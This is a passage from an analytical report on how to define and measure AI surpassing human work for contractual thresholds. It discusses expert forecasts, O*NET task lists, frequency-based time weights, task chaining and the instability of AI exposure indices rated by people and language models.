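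Grace and colleagues report that the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through specific cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not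 when they read "tasks", or thought about when firms would adopt the machines despite being told not to.

The last two explanations would worry someone drafting a contract, because a judge or panel could read a clause in the same ways. But survey respondents answer quickly and without lawyers, so a carefully argued case would probably not produce a 69-year disagreement.

More precise wording doesn't necessarily change people's answers. Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold from every task to over 90% of tasks, named the median paid worker as the standard and dropped the cost requirement. These changes should have made the event easier to reach. Yet their 2019 respondents gave a median date of 2060, compared with 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 survey by the same method. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different people, but it suggests that many forecasters respond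 to a general idea of human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact definition.

The dates themselves are now mostly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

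Newer forecasts disagree by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed by its definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. They had moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of an independent estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

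Lifland and colleagues mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That standard is higher than the institute's, but their date is about twenty years earlier, so the difference must come mainly from disagreement about the pace of progress, which better definitions can't remove.

People also differ about how much of their own work AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the jobs, since Anthropic employs many programmers and few cleaners. A threshold for the whole economy has to combine both kinds of work, and opinions from either group would be a poor substitute for testing.

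### Whether to measure work at all

An economic definition measures something society cares about, but the result depends on market conditions as well as ability. If a clause requires AI to be cheaper than workers, a system may pass when the price of computing halves, even though its abilities haven't improved, and may fail again if a recession cuts wages. Aguilera Briones accepts a measure that combines the two for forecasting effects on labour but thinks nobody should present it as a direct measurement of cognition without further argument.

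Aguilera Briones's framework, DAF-AGI, scores definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute over whether a system has met them. The Charter's definition gets "partial" on all five criteria:

- **Testing:** people could measure the work in principle, but the definition doesn't settle whether AI must be able to do it or must actually be doing it.
- **Breadth:** the definition covers many fields, but whoever applies it can choose the occupations.
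- **Autonomy:** the word appears without any condition that a judge could check.
- **Comparison:** the definition implies a human worker but gives no percentile, cost or quality.
- **Stability:** there is no record of versions to fix how the list of occupations should change over time.

A longer definition could fix most of these faults. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, already specifies a percentile, a cost limit and a base year. The first fault would be harder to fix by wording alone, since Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone can determine what is feasible without seeing AI deployed.

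By comparison, a definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks on which AI beats humans scores "partial" on testing and "low" on everything else. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and no independent raters have tried the framework. The scores also apply only to settling disputes. Aguilera Briones notes that false alarms can be acceptable in a trigger for safety measures when they would be unacceptable in a public verdict on AGI.

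One of the two highest-scoring definitions deliberately leaves out economics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on decades of ability tests, and adapts such tests for AI. The tests give a score from 0% to 100% across ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

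This score is a weighted share too, but each ability counts for 10% regardless of what employers pay for it, so the weights don't shift as the economy changes. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Equal weights are still a choice, and someone who thought memory mattered twice as much as speed would get a different total.

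Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They leave out physical skills and economically valuable specialised knowledge, so a system could score 100% without knowing enough tax law to work as an accountant. Conversely, a system that forgot everything between assignments would lose marks for memory but might still do a great deal of paid work if each assignment came with the necessary documents.

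The definition does better than the Charter's on testing and comparison because it names a reference group and specifies tasks that outsiders can check. But Aguilera Briones cautions that a test that works well on people may not measure the same ability in a machine. To use the score in a clause about wages or profits, someone would also have to show how it relates to paid work.

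## Choosing the list of tasks

The task share is a sum over a list of tasks, so a clause that uses it needs a list attached. Most researchers who study AI and work take their list from O\*NET, a database designed to describe occupations. Some of its features hardly matter for that purpose but would matter a great deal in a contract.

### What O\*NET contains

O\*NET divides American work into 1,016 occupational titles and has detailed data on 923 of them, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. The *Data Dictionary* (2026) for release 30.2 gives a total of 18,796 task statements, or about 20 per occupation.

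Analysts write these statements, mainly from online sources, because O\*NET considers this quicker and cheaper than surveying people. The U.S. Department of Labor then picks businesses at random and asks people there who do the job to rate the tasks on a standard questionnaire. When an occupation has few workers, or they are hard to find, experts answer instead. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires these experts to have worked in the occupation for at least a year and to have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) explains that workers and experts can also write in tasks missing from the list.

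Each worker first says whether a task is part of the job. Those who say yes rate its importance from 1 to 5 and choose one of seven options for how often they do it. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of workers say it is part of the job and its average importance is at least 3. All other rated tasks are "supplemental".

O\*NET keeps the wording and the ratings in separate files. In the first, a typical line for cardiologists is "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements." In the second, task 23756, which belongs to shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, has these ratings:

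| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it part of the job? | Yes, for 100% of 66 workers |
| How important is it? | 4.84 out of 5 |
| How often do they do it? | Hourly or more 7.0%, several times daily 0.3%, daily 83.3%, more than weekly 4.9%, more than monthly 4.3%, more than yearly 0.2% |

This is clearly a core task, but its ratings are not precise enough to justify the decimals. Only 61 people answered the frequency question, and the 95% confidence interval for the share answering "daily" runs from 50% to 96%.

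### What the list leaves out

O\*NET refreshes some part of every occupation's profile each year, but it updates the task ratings much more slowly. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that the main yearly updates from release 26.0 to release 30.0 each renewed the task ratings of 78 to 100 occupations. At that pace, updating every occupation's ratings takes more than ten years. The newest release, 31.0, covered 205 occupations, and if that pace continued, a full update would take under five years. A clause with 2026 as its base year would therefore rely on descriptions of work that O\*NET collected over perhaps a decade. If ordinary software took over some of those tasks in the meantime, AI could get credit for work that people had already stopped doing.

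New kinds of work also enter the list slowly. O\*NET keeps a separate file of emerging tasks that analysts propose for future surveys. Release 29.2 still listed "Conduct employee safety training" as a new task for geothermal production managers, dated July 2011. For drone work in 55 occupations, O\*NET sped up the process by having ChatGPT suggest tasks for experts to review. That may be sensible for a database, but it would be awkward in a contract with OpenAI, because the company's own product would have helped choose the tasks.

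Changes in O\*NET's rules can also move the task share. Release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance for keeping a task from 10% to 25% of workers, which affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations beyond those due for an update. If AI was weak at the dropped tasks, the share rose without any progress in AI. Whoever drafts a clause should therefore name one release in it and keep a copy of that release.

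Some tasks have no importance ratings. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) found valid ratings for 17,951 of the tasks in release 30.2, and none for any task in 26 occupations. It left out the unrated tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) filled in missing ratings with the median. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different totals, so the clause has to specify one.

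O\*NET also covers only the United States, which is a problem for a promise to benefit the whole world. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño mapped its tasks to ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, and weighted them by employment in 146 countries. By their ratings, AI agents could at least partly take over 48.7% of employment in high-income countries but only 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people farm or do other manual work. This comparison assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere, and O\*NET has few tasks for agriculture.

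Task lists leave out the work that happens between tasks, and this gap is the hardest to fill. The cardiology entry doesn't record who is responsible if the figure is wrong, or how an experienced doctor knows that a reading looks odd. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño added accountability and trust to their ratings as separate barriers because a task can be technically easy for AI and still legally require a person's signature. If AI could do every listed task in a job but a person was still in charge of it, the task share would overstate how much of the job AI had taken over.

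Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that such limits compound when policy analysts reuse scores built on these tasks, because the original caveats are often left out. A contract that used these scores would have to state the caveats in the clause itself.

### From frequency to working time

O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Many studies avoid the problem by counting all tasks equally or counting core tasks double. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead estimates working time from the frequency data.

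They first convert each answer into a number of times per year:

| Answer | Times per year |
|---|---|
| Not part of the job | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

They then average these numbers across workers and divide by the total for the occupation:

πₖ = μₖ / Σ μⱼ

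Here μₖ is the average number of times per year that workers do task k, Σ μⱼ is the total for all tasks in the occupation, and πₖ is the task's share of the job. For the shuttle drivers' task, the "daily" answers contribute 83.3% × 260 = 216, the "hourly or more" answers 7.0% × 2,080 = 146, and the rest about 9, for a total of 371 times a year. Nearly two-fifths of that total comes from the 7% who answered "hourly or more", probably only a few people.

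Bouquet and Sheffi give farm labour contractors as a full example. This occupation has seven tasks, so a simple average would give each of them 14%. Weighted by frequency, supervising workers makes up 24% of the job and taking them to their work sites only 6%. AI that could do only one of these two tasks would therefore score 24% or 6%, depending on the task, instead of 14%.

These figures represent shares of time only if every task takes the same amount of time each time it is done. If a trip to the fields took four times as long as each of the other tasks, its share would rise from 6% to 20%. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by doubling the time for all non-routine tasks, and their original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they multiplied the time by five, the figure fell to 56%. They argue that durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor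 of ten, while frequencies differ by a factor of up to 2,080.

That seems too optimistic. An accountant may answer an email in three minutes and spend three weeks on the annual accounts. The test also gave every non-routine task the same extra time, so it couldn't reveal large errors for individual tasks. The errors probably favour AI, because frequency counts give too much weight to short tasks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that tasks AI could take over completely were most common at around 12 minutes of human work.

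Time shares are still useful because they show that a few tasks make up a large part of most jobs. On average, the three biggest tasks account for 31% of the work. In a typical job with 19 tasks, equal weights would give any three of them 16%. The shares correlate only moderately with O\*NET's importance ratings, which makes sense because an airline pilot's most important task may be an emergency landing that they never have to make.

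The parties to a contract could get better estimates by paying for a survey in the base year that asks a sample of workers to record their hours by task. Bouquet and Sheffi recommend checking their own estimates against time-use data, and they could cover only 661 occupations after excluding unreliable entries.

### When tasks depend on one another

Even if we knew exactly what share of working time each task takes, we wouldn't know whether tasks can be added up. When AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the employer still needs someone for the tenth. If that person must first read everything the AI did, the employer may save little time. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, similarly objects to treating a job as a checklist, because the remaining tasks may expand or change character once AI takes over the others.

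Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, develop a theory in which the steps of a job depend on their neighbours. A worker who gives AI a single step has to check the result. If AI does several consecutive steps, which the paper calls a chain, the worker checks only the last one. The drawback is that one failed step spoils the whole chain, and the AI has to start again. The expected human time is

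T = c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where c is the time needed to check the final result once and each q is the AI's chance of success on one step. Demirer and colleagues give this example:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's result | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is judged separately, only the third is worth giving to AI. The worker then spends 25 + 6 on the first two steps and 4/0.9 = 4.4 on checking the third, for a total of 35.4. If AI does all three, it succeeds about 26% of the time, but each failed attempt takes only a quick check, so the expected time is 4/0.2565 = 15.6, less than half as long. A test of separate steps would therefore count only one of the three as worth giving to AI, even though the firm would save more time by having AI do them all.

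The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best to use no AI. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm gives both to AI. The list of steps is the same in both cases, and O\*NET doesn't record their order.

The theory assumes that a worker can spot any failure by looking at the final result, and that the only loss from a failed attempt is the time spent checking it. Both assumptions are more realistic for a computer program that either runs or doesn't than for a medical report with an error buried in the middle.

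Some evidence suggests that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET tasks with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. After adjusting for differences between types of work, they found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be used for a task if it was also used for the task just before or after. AI use two tasks away made almost no difference. The average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45, longer than expected by chance, though most runs were still a single task. They also found longer runs than expected by chance in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. Counting tasks separately may therefore cause only modest errors so far, but the theory predicts longer chains as AI becomes more reliable, and a threshold has to work at that later stage.

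The theory is about what firms would choose to do, so it is a stronger objection to a threshold based on use or replacement than to one based on ability. By the same arithmetic, separate tests seem to overstate ability. A system with a 95% success rate on each of ten steps completes all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its failures are independent.

### Complete pieces of work

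Using larger units is one way to answer the objection. Demirer and colleagues treat a whole chain, including the check at the end, as a single task. A threshold could likewise be based on a list of finished results, such as a complete loan recommendation, with AI given credit only if it produces the whole result. The steps within each result could then depend on one another without distorting the total. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI on professional work, also grades finished products.

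But the result now depends on how the work is divided into pieces. In the credit analyst example, AI that beat the best analysts at ratios and reports, but not at reading statements, had a task share of 25%. If those three tasks count as one piece of work, a loan recommendation, the share is zero.

Someone drafting a clause could divide work into tasks at the points where one person normally hands a result to another. People tend to check work at those points anyway, and records of what they accepted or sent back could help set the standard for AI.

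### Cutting the list down

Testing AI on all of O\*NET's nearly 19,000 tasks would be very expensive, so researchers usually filter the list first. Shao and colleagues kept only tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. They then dropped occupations for which they had recruited fewer than ten workers, a criterion unrelated to AI. This left 844 tasks in 104 occupations, less than 5% of O\*NET's list.

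del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, filtered more strictly. They began with 2,058 core tasks in management, business and finance, and computing. Only 149 of them, or 7%, could be tested with text alone and without tools such as a spreadsheet or web search. This reflects the limits of their exams more than the limits of AI, since current systems use such tools routinely.

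Filtering the task list is harmless in a study that reports the filter, but in a contract it can decide whether the threshold is met. With all tasks counted equally, if AI could do all 2,131 computer-based tasks and nothing else, it would score 100% on the filtered list and about 11% on the full one. A clause about computer-based work can use the filtered list, provided it doesn't describe the result as "most economically valuable work". Another problem is that the monthly rule removes long annual jobs, such as preparing a company's accounts.

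Testing a random sample of tasks would take less work than testing the full list, and would still estimate the share for the full list. If all tasks counted equally, testing 400 of them would usually give the share to within about five percentage points. If some tasks counted more than others, a tester could make those tasks more likely to be chosen. This would probably help a lot, because Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the top 10% of tasks account for 61% of all the working time in their data.

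### Other lists

Several other lists could replace O\*NET's tasks.

| List | Contents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET detailed work activities | 2,087 activities shared between occupations | United States |
| ESCO, the European skills classification | 8,229 essential skills, as used by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Europe |
| APQC's Process Classification Framework | 13,482 steps in the order people do them, as used by Demirer and colleagues | Business operations |
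| AI agent "skills" on GitHub, a site for sharing code | About 888,000 files of instructions, as used by Lee and colleagues | Whatever people choose to share |

Testing work activities would take much less work than testing tasks, since there are about nine tasks for every activity. But Shao and colleagues rejected isolated activities such as "translate information" because they don't reflect what people are responsible for in their jobs. A single pass or fail for each activity could also hide large differences in AI use between its tasks. Demirer and colleagues looked at 1,748 activities that appear in more than one occupation and found that 534 included both tasks people used Claude for and tasks they didn't.

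ESCO is linked to the classification that most countries use for their employment figures, so it is attractive for an international commitment. But it lists skills, and it is harder to tell whether AI has a skill than whether it has completed a task such as a tax return. APQC's framework records the order of tasks, which O\*NET does not, but it covers business processes such as procurement and leaves out most other work.

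The GitHub files are the only list of the four that grows by itself. Each file contains instructions for an AI agent to carry out a procedure, and Lee and colleagues measured how closely the files match O\*NET tasks. They can repeat the measurement at any time, so it may give an early sign of which work people are handing over to AI agents. The collection is a poor basis for a task share because it contains only work that someone has already tried to automate and made public. Lee and colleagues designed their index to compare occupations and don't interpret its absolute level.

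A list that updates automatically would also undermine a base year, since the tasks would keep changing after both sides had signed. It makes more sense to keep the list fixed and update the tests. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had a language model write a practical exam, an answer key and a grading program for each of their tasks. Someone could generate new exams for the same tasks every year so that AI developers couldn't train their systems on the old ones, although a person would still need to check that each exam tested the task fairly.

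## Rating which tasks AI can do

Even when a clause has a task list attached, someone must still decide whether AI can do each task, which means setting aᵢ to 1 or 0 in the formula for the task share. Most researchers have asked people or language models to judge the tasks, rather than testing AI on each one, and have averaged the answers into an exposure index. Governments and international organisations already use these indices to plan retraining, as the economist Michelle Yin points out in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). The indices cover nearly every occupation, so they are the obvious source of a ready-made number.

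### Abilities, patents and a rubric

Two well-known indices predate ChatGPT and now matter mainly as history. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, connected AI to jobs through human abilities. Boston University's *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the dataset that grew out of this work. The method has three steps:

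1. Take ten common applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation.
2. Ask crowd workers how closely each application relates to each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as memorisation.
3. Average the answers for each occupation, with more weight on the abilities it relies on most.

The final exposure scores in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) average zero by construction and range from −2.67 to 1.53 across 774 occupations. A score of zero means that an occupation is about as exposed as the average one, but it doesn't show whether AI can do any of that occupation's work.

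The economist Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with O\*NET's task descriptions. A task scores highly if many patents describe something similar. The score reflects what inventors are trying to build, which may never work, and misses AI that nobody patents. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used both indices and a third, and noted that each makes different assumptions about what AI can do.

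Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked about tasks directly. Their rubric has three main labels, which they combined into three measures:

| Label | Meaning | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone can at least halve the time at equal quality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | A language model alone can't, but software built on top of it could | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

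"Equal quality" means whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because raters could interpret it easily.

Suppose the bank's credit analyst's work on ratios and reports (10 hours a week) is rated E1. Reading statements and watching borrowers (22 hours) are rated E2, because a model would need a connection to the bank's records. Talking to applicants and to the loan committee (8 hours) is rated E0. Weighted by hours, the job's exposure is 25% under α, 52.5% under β and 80% under ζ.

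The researchers and a group of annotators from OpenAI's alignment work rated the activities in O\*NET, and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The average scores for tasks were similar, though not identical:

| Rater | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 35% | 56% |

If a clause written in 2023 was set to take effect once more than half of all tasks were exposed under ζ, it would have taken effect on the day of signing according to GPT-4's ratings, but not according to the human ratings.

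The two sets of ratings also differed more on individual tasks than these averages suggest. Under β, people and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6% of tasks. GPT-4's own ratings matched on only 76% of tasks when the researchers changed the wording of the rubric. Agreement between people and GPT-4 was higher under α, at 80.8%, but only about 15% of tasks get the E1 label, so two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time.

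Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their method. The annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they usually couldn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. The method gave no extra weight to the tasks that matter most in a job, so barbers received reasonably high exposure scores. The rubric also referred to models like GPT-3.5. As Lund and colleagues point out, the scores describe what was technically feasible in early 2023, yet they remain a foundation of the debate about AI and jobs.

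### Adding records of use

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study that Anthropic published, combined the 2023 scores with records of what people use Claude for. Their score for a task is

rᵢ = 1{uᵢ ≥ 100} × 1{βᵢ ≥ 0.5} × mᵢ

and the score for an occupation is the weighted average

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

- 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.
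- uᵢ is the number of times the task appears in a sample of work-related Claude traffic. The minimum of 100 is about 0.0025% of that traffic.
- βᵢ is the task's β score from Eloundou and colleagues.
- mᵢ runs from 0.5, if people only use Claude for help, to 1, if Claude does the task automatically.
- wᵢ is the share of working time the task takes, which Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate.

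Suppose Claude writes the credit analyst's reports automatically and helps with statements and ratios, but hardly anyone uses it to watch borrowers. The score is then (8 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 40 = 37.5%. If banks later had Claude talk to all their applicants, the score wouldn't change, because that task is E0 and fails the condition on β.

This filter caps the whole measure. In 2023, GPT-4 labelled only about 55% of tasks as E1 or E2. If all tasks counted equally, the measure could never rise above about 55%, no matter what AI could do, so a threshold of 60% would be impossible to reach. The filter has excluded little so far, since 97% of the tasks that Anthropic observed passed it, but a commitment about future AI would have to work for much longer.

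Observed usage is still far below the share of tasks rated feasible. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could do 94% of tasks according to the 2023 scores, while Claude's usage covered 33%. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks slow adoption. For example, authorising drug refills is rated E1, but Claude hadn't been observed doing it. People may also have been using another company's model, which Anthropic's records don't cover.

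The people in those records aren't typical workers either. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measured the mismatch by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, so ψ is about 9. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, so ψ is about 0.08.

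Yin and Ogut repeated a standard analysis of employment after ChatGPT's release, changing only the usage data. Switching from Claude's consumer traffic to its business traffic reversed the sign of the result in every data release that allowed the comparison. When they reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93% for Claude and 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the general workforce.

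Their exposure score weights occupations by their share of conversations, while the formula above only requires a task to pass a minimum. So the percentages may not carry over exactly to Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, but the same problem applies, because a task in an overrepresented occupation reaches 100 observations sooner. A threshold based on one company's records could be met because the company cut its prices or signed a large customer, without any change in what AI can do.

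### The same rubric with different raters

Re-rating the tasks with newer models can update the 2023 scores, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and the same O\*NET tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement between pairs of models was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude, for example, rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as much less exposed.

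Researchers then use such scores in other estimates. A typical study compares how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more exposed and less exposed places. When the rater changes, places move between the two groups. Yin and colleagues found that the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated the tasks. The estimate for counties went from a statistically significant fall in employment to a small rise that could have been due to chance.

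If the errors were purely random, they would tend to blur the comparison and pull the estimate towards zero. But a model may systematically overrate AI's ability to do certain kinds of work, such as accountancy. If employment in that work is changing for other reasons, the error can push the estimate in either direction, and more data wouldn't correct it.

Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI to rate what AI can do. They warn that researchers can't update old scores by giving the old rubric to a new model, since the new model may simply give higher scores. If a threshold is measured against a base year, the task share could double between 2026 and 2030 just because the rater changed. Keeping the same rater doesn't solve the problem, since a 2026 model would have no information about 2030 systems unless someone supplied it.

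More specific questions might reduce the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how easily developers could train AI on a task through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. An AI model first classifies each task by whether it needs a body, then scores those that don't from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as how easily someone can verify the result and whether a computer can simulate the setting. Three models gave average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and their scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97.

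This is much closer agreement than Yin and colleagues found, but the rubric may not be the only reason. The models were newer, and about 44% of tasks scored zero in the main ratings only because they were physical, which is relatively easy to judge. The index also measures what AI could learn, and a score of 29 doesn't mean that AI can do 29% of the tasks or the work.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

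Even if every rater gave every task the same label, someone would still have to decide how much an E2 task counts. Eloundou and colleagues' preferred measure, β, gives it half the credit of an E1 task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, replaced the half with a variable:

- E1 tasks score 1.
- E2 tasks, including those that need image or video understanding, score δ, which can be anything from 0 to 1.
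- E0 tasks score 0.

They applied this to the 2023 labels and to a new index of their own, for which seven openly available models rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks. The rubric was rewritten for 2026 and assumes the AI can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The models received news and research passages about each task and had to identify the step that takes up most of the task's time. One version of the index averages the seven models' ratings equally, and the other weights them to bring the result closer to observed Claude usage.

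The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 tasks (δ) | 2023 scores | New index | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 scores, raising δ increases the number of highly exposed workers from 5.5 million (about 4% of workers in the data) to 74.1 million (about 57%), although no labels change. The choice of δ would therefore determine whether a clause requiring "most workers" to be in highly exposed occupations was met. The count rises quickly because many occupations consist largely of E2 tasks and cross the one-half threshold together as δ rises. The credit analyst's exposure, for example, is (10 + 22δ)/40, which is above one half only if δ is greater than about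 0.45.

The new index changes less with δ because its raters used the E2 label less. GPT-4 applied that label to 41.4% of tasks in 2023, while the seven models applied it to between 12% and 24%. Six of the seven also gave the E1 label to more tasks than GPT-4 had. As a result, the new index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 scores when δ is 0 and fewer when δ is 1, so someone could report either a rise or a fall in exposure since 2023 by choosing δ.

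Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the choice of δ. Evidence could show that a piece of software is feasible, what it would cost and roughly when it might arrive, but not whether a worker counts as exposed today because of a program that doesn't exist yet. That depends on what the number is used for. A government planning retraining over ten years has good reason to count future software. A promise that takes effect when AI "outperforms" people seems to require a δ of zero, because the verb is in the present tense. Once someone builds the software, the task's label should change to E1, and δ no longer matters for it.

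Predicting where people use AI wouldn't settle which weight to use either, even if both parties to a contract agreed to choose it that way. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) looked for the weight that best predicted AI use in a survey of British workers, using ratings from nine language models. For eight of the models, the best weight fell between −0.08 and 0.73, with an average of 0.33. For the ninth it was 2.04, which would make future software count for about twice as much as AI that already works. Replacing 0.5 with the best weight barely improved the predictions for any of the models.

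The information given to the raters also made a large difference. With δ at 0.5 and no fitting to Claude usage, the seven models put 69.0 million workers in highly exposed occupations when they saw only the task and the rubric. The figure fell to 39.0 million when they also saw the articles, workplace details and extra instructions. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, argued for giving models such evidence, and some of the changes look sensible. In the version fitted to Claude usage, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 under the 2023 scores to 0.21, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

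The fitting step adds its own bias. More than 92% of tasks show no Claude usage by Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, so the fit gives the most weight to models with low ratings, and one of them gets half the total. All seven models are also much smaller than the leading AI systems they were rating, and no person checked their labels.

### Rankings and levels

Defenders of exposure indices can point out that most research needs to know only which jobs are more exposed than others, not how exposed each job is. This is true of a study of whether AI affects wages, for example, and raters agree fairly well on the order. Henseke and colleagues had their nine models rate 44 general work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. The rank correlation between any two models (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs with exposure above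 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

Changing the time threshold had a similar effect. Henseke and colleagues normally asked whether AI could cut the time a task takes by a quarter. When they raised the threshold to half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs hardly changed.

Yin disagrees about the rankings. She told Northwestern University that the rankings from the models she tested "barely correlate with each other". The answer format may be part of the reason. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric makes the rater choose one label, even for a borderline task, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each label. When they had the same model choose a single label instead, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with its probabilities. Rankings also depend on δ. Mouchel and colleagues found a rank correlation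 of 0.92 between the 2023 scores and their fitted index with δ at 0.5, but only 0.54 with δ at 0.

Researchers can also combine several raters. Averaging all nine raised the reliability of Henseke and colleagues' ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then ran each analysis nine times, once per model, and reported the full range of results. For a single summary they used a formula from the statistician Donald Rubin:

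V = W + (1 + 1/n)B

V is the total variance (the square of the standard error), W is the average variance of the separate estimates, B is the variance between raters and n is the number of raters. Disagreement between raters made up about 5% of V in the analysis of pay, but 92% in the first analysis of job vacancies. A reader who saw only one rater's result for vacancies would have been far too confident in it.

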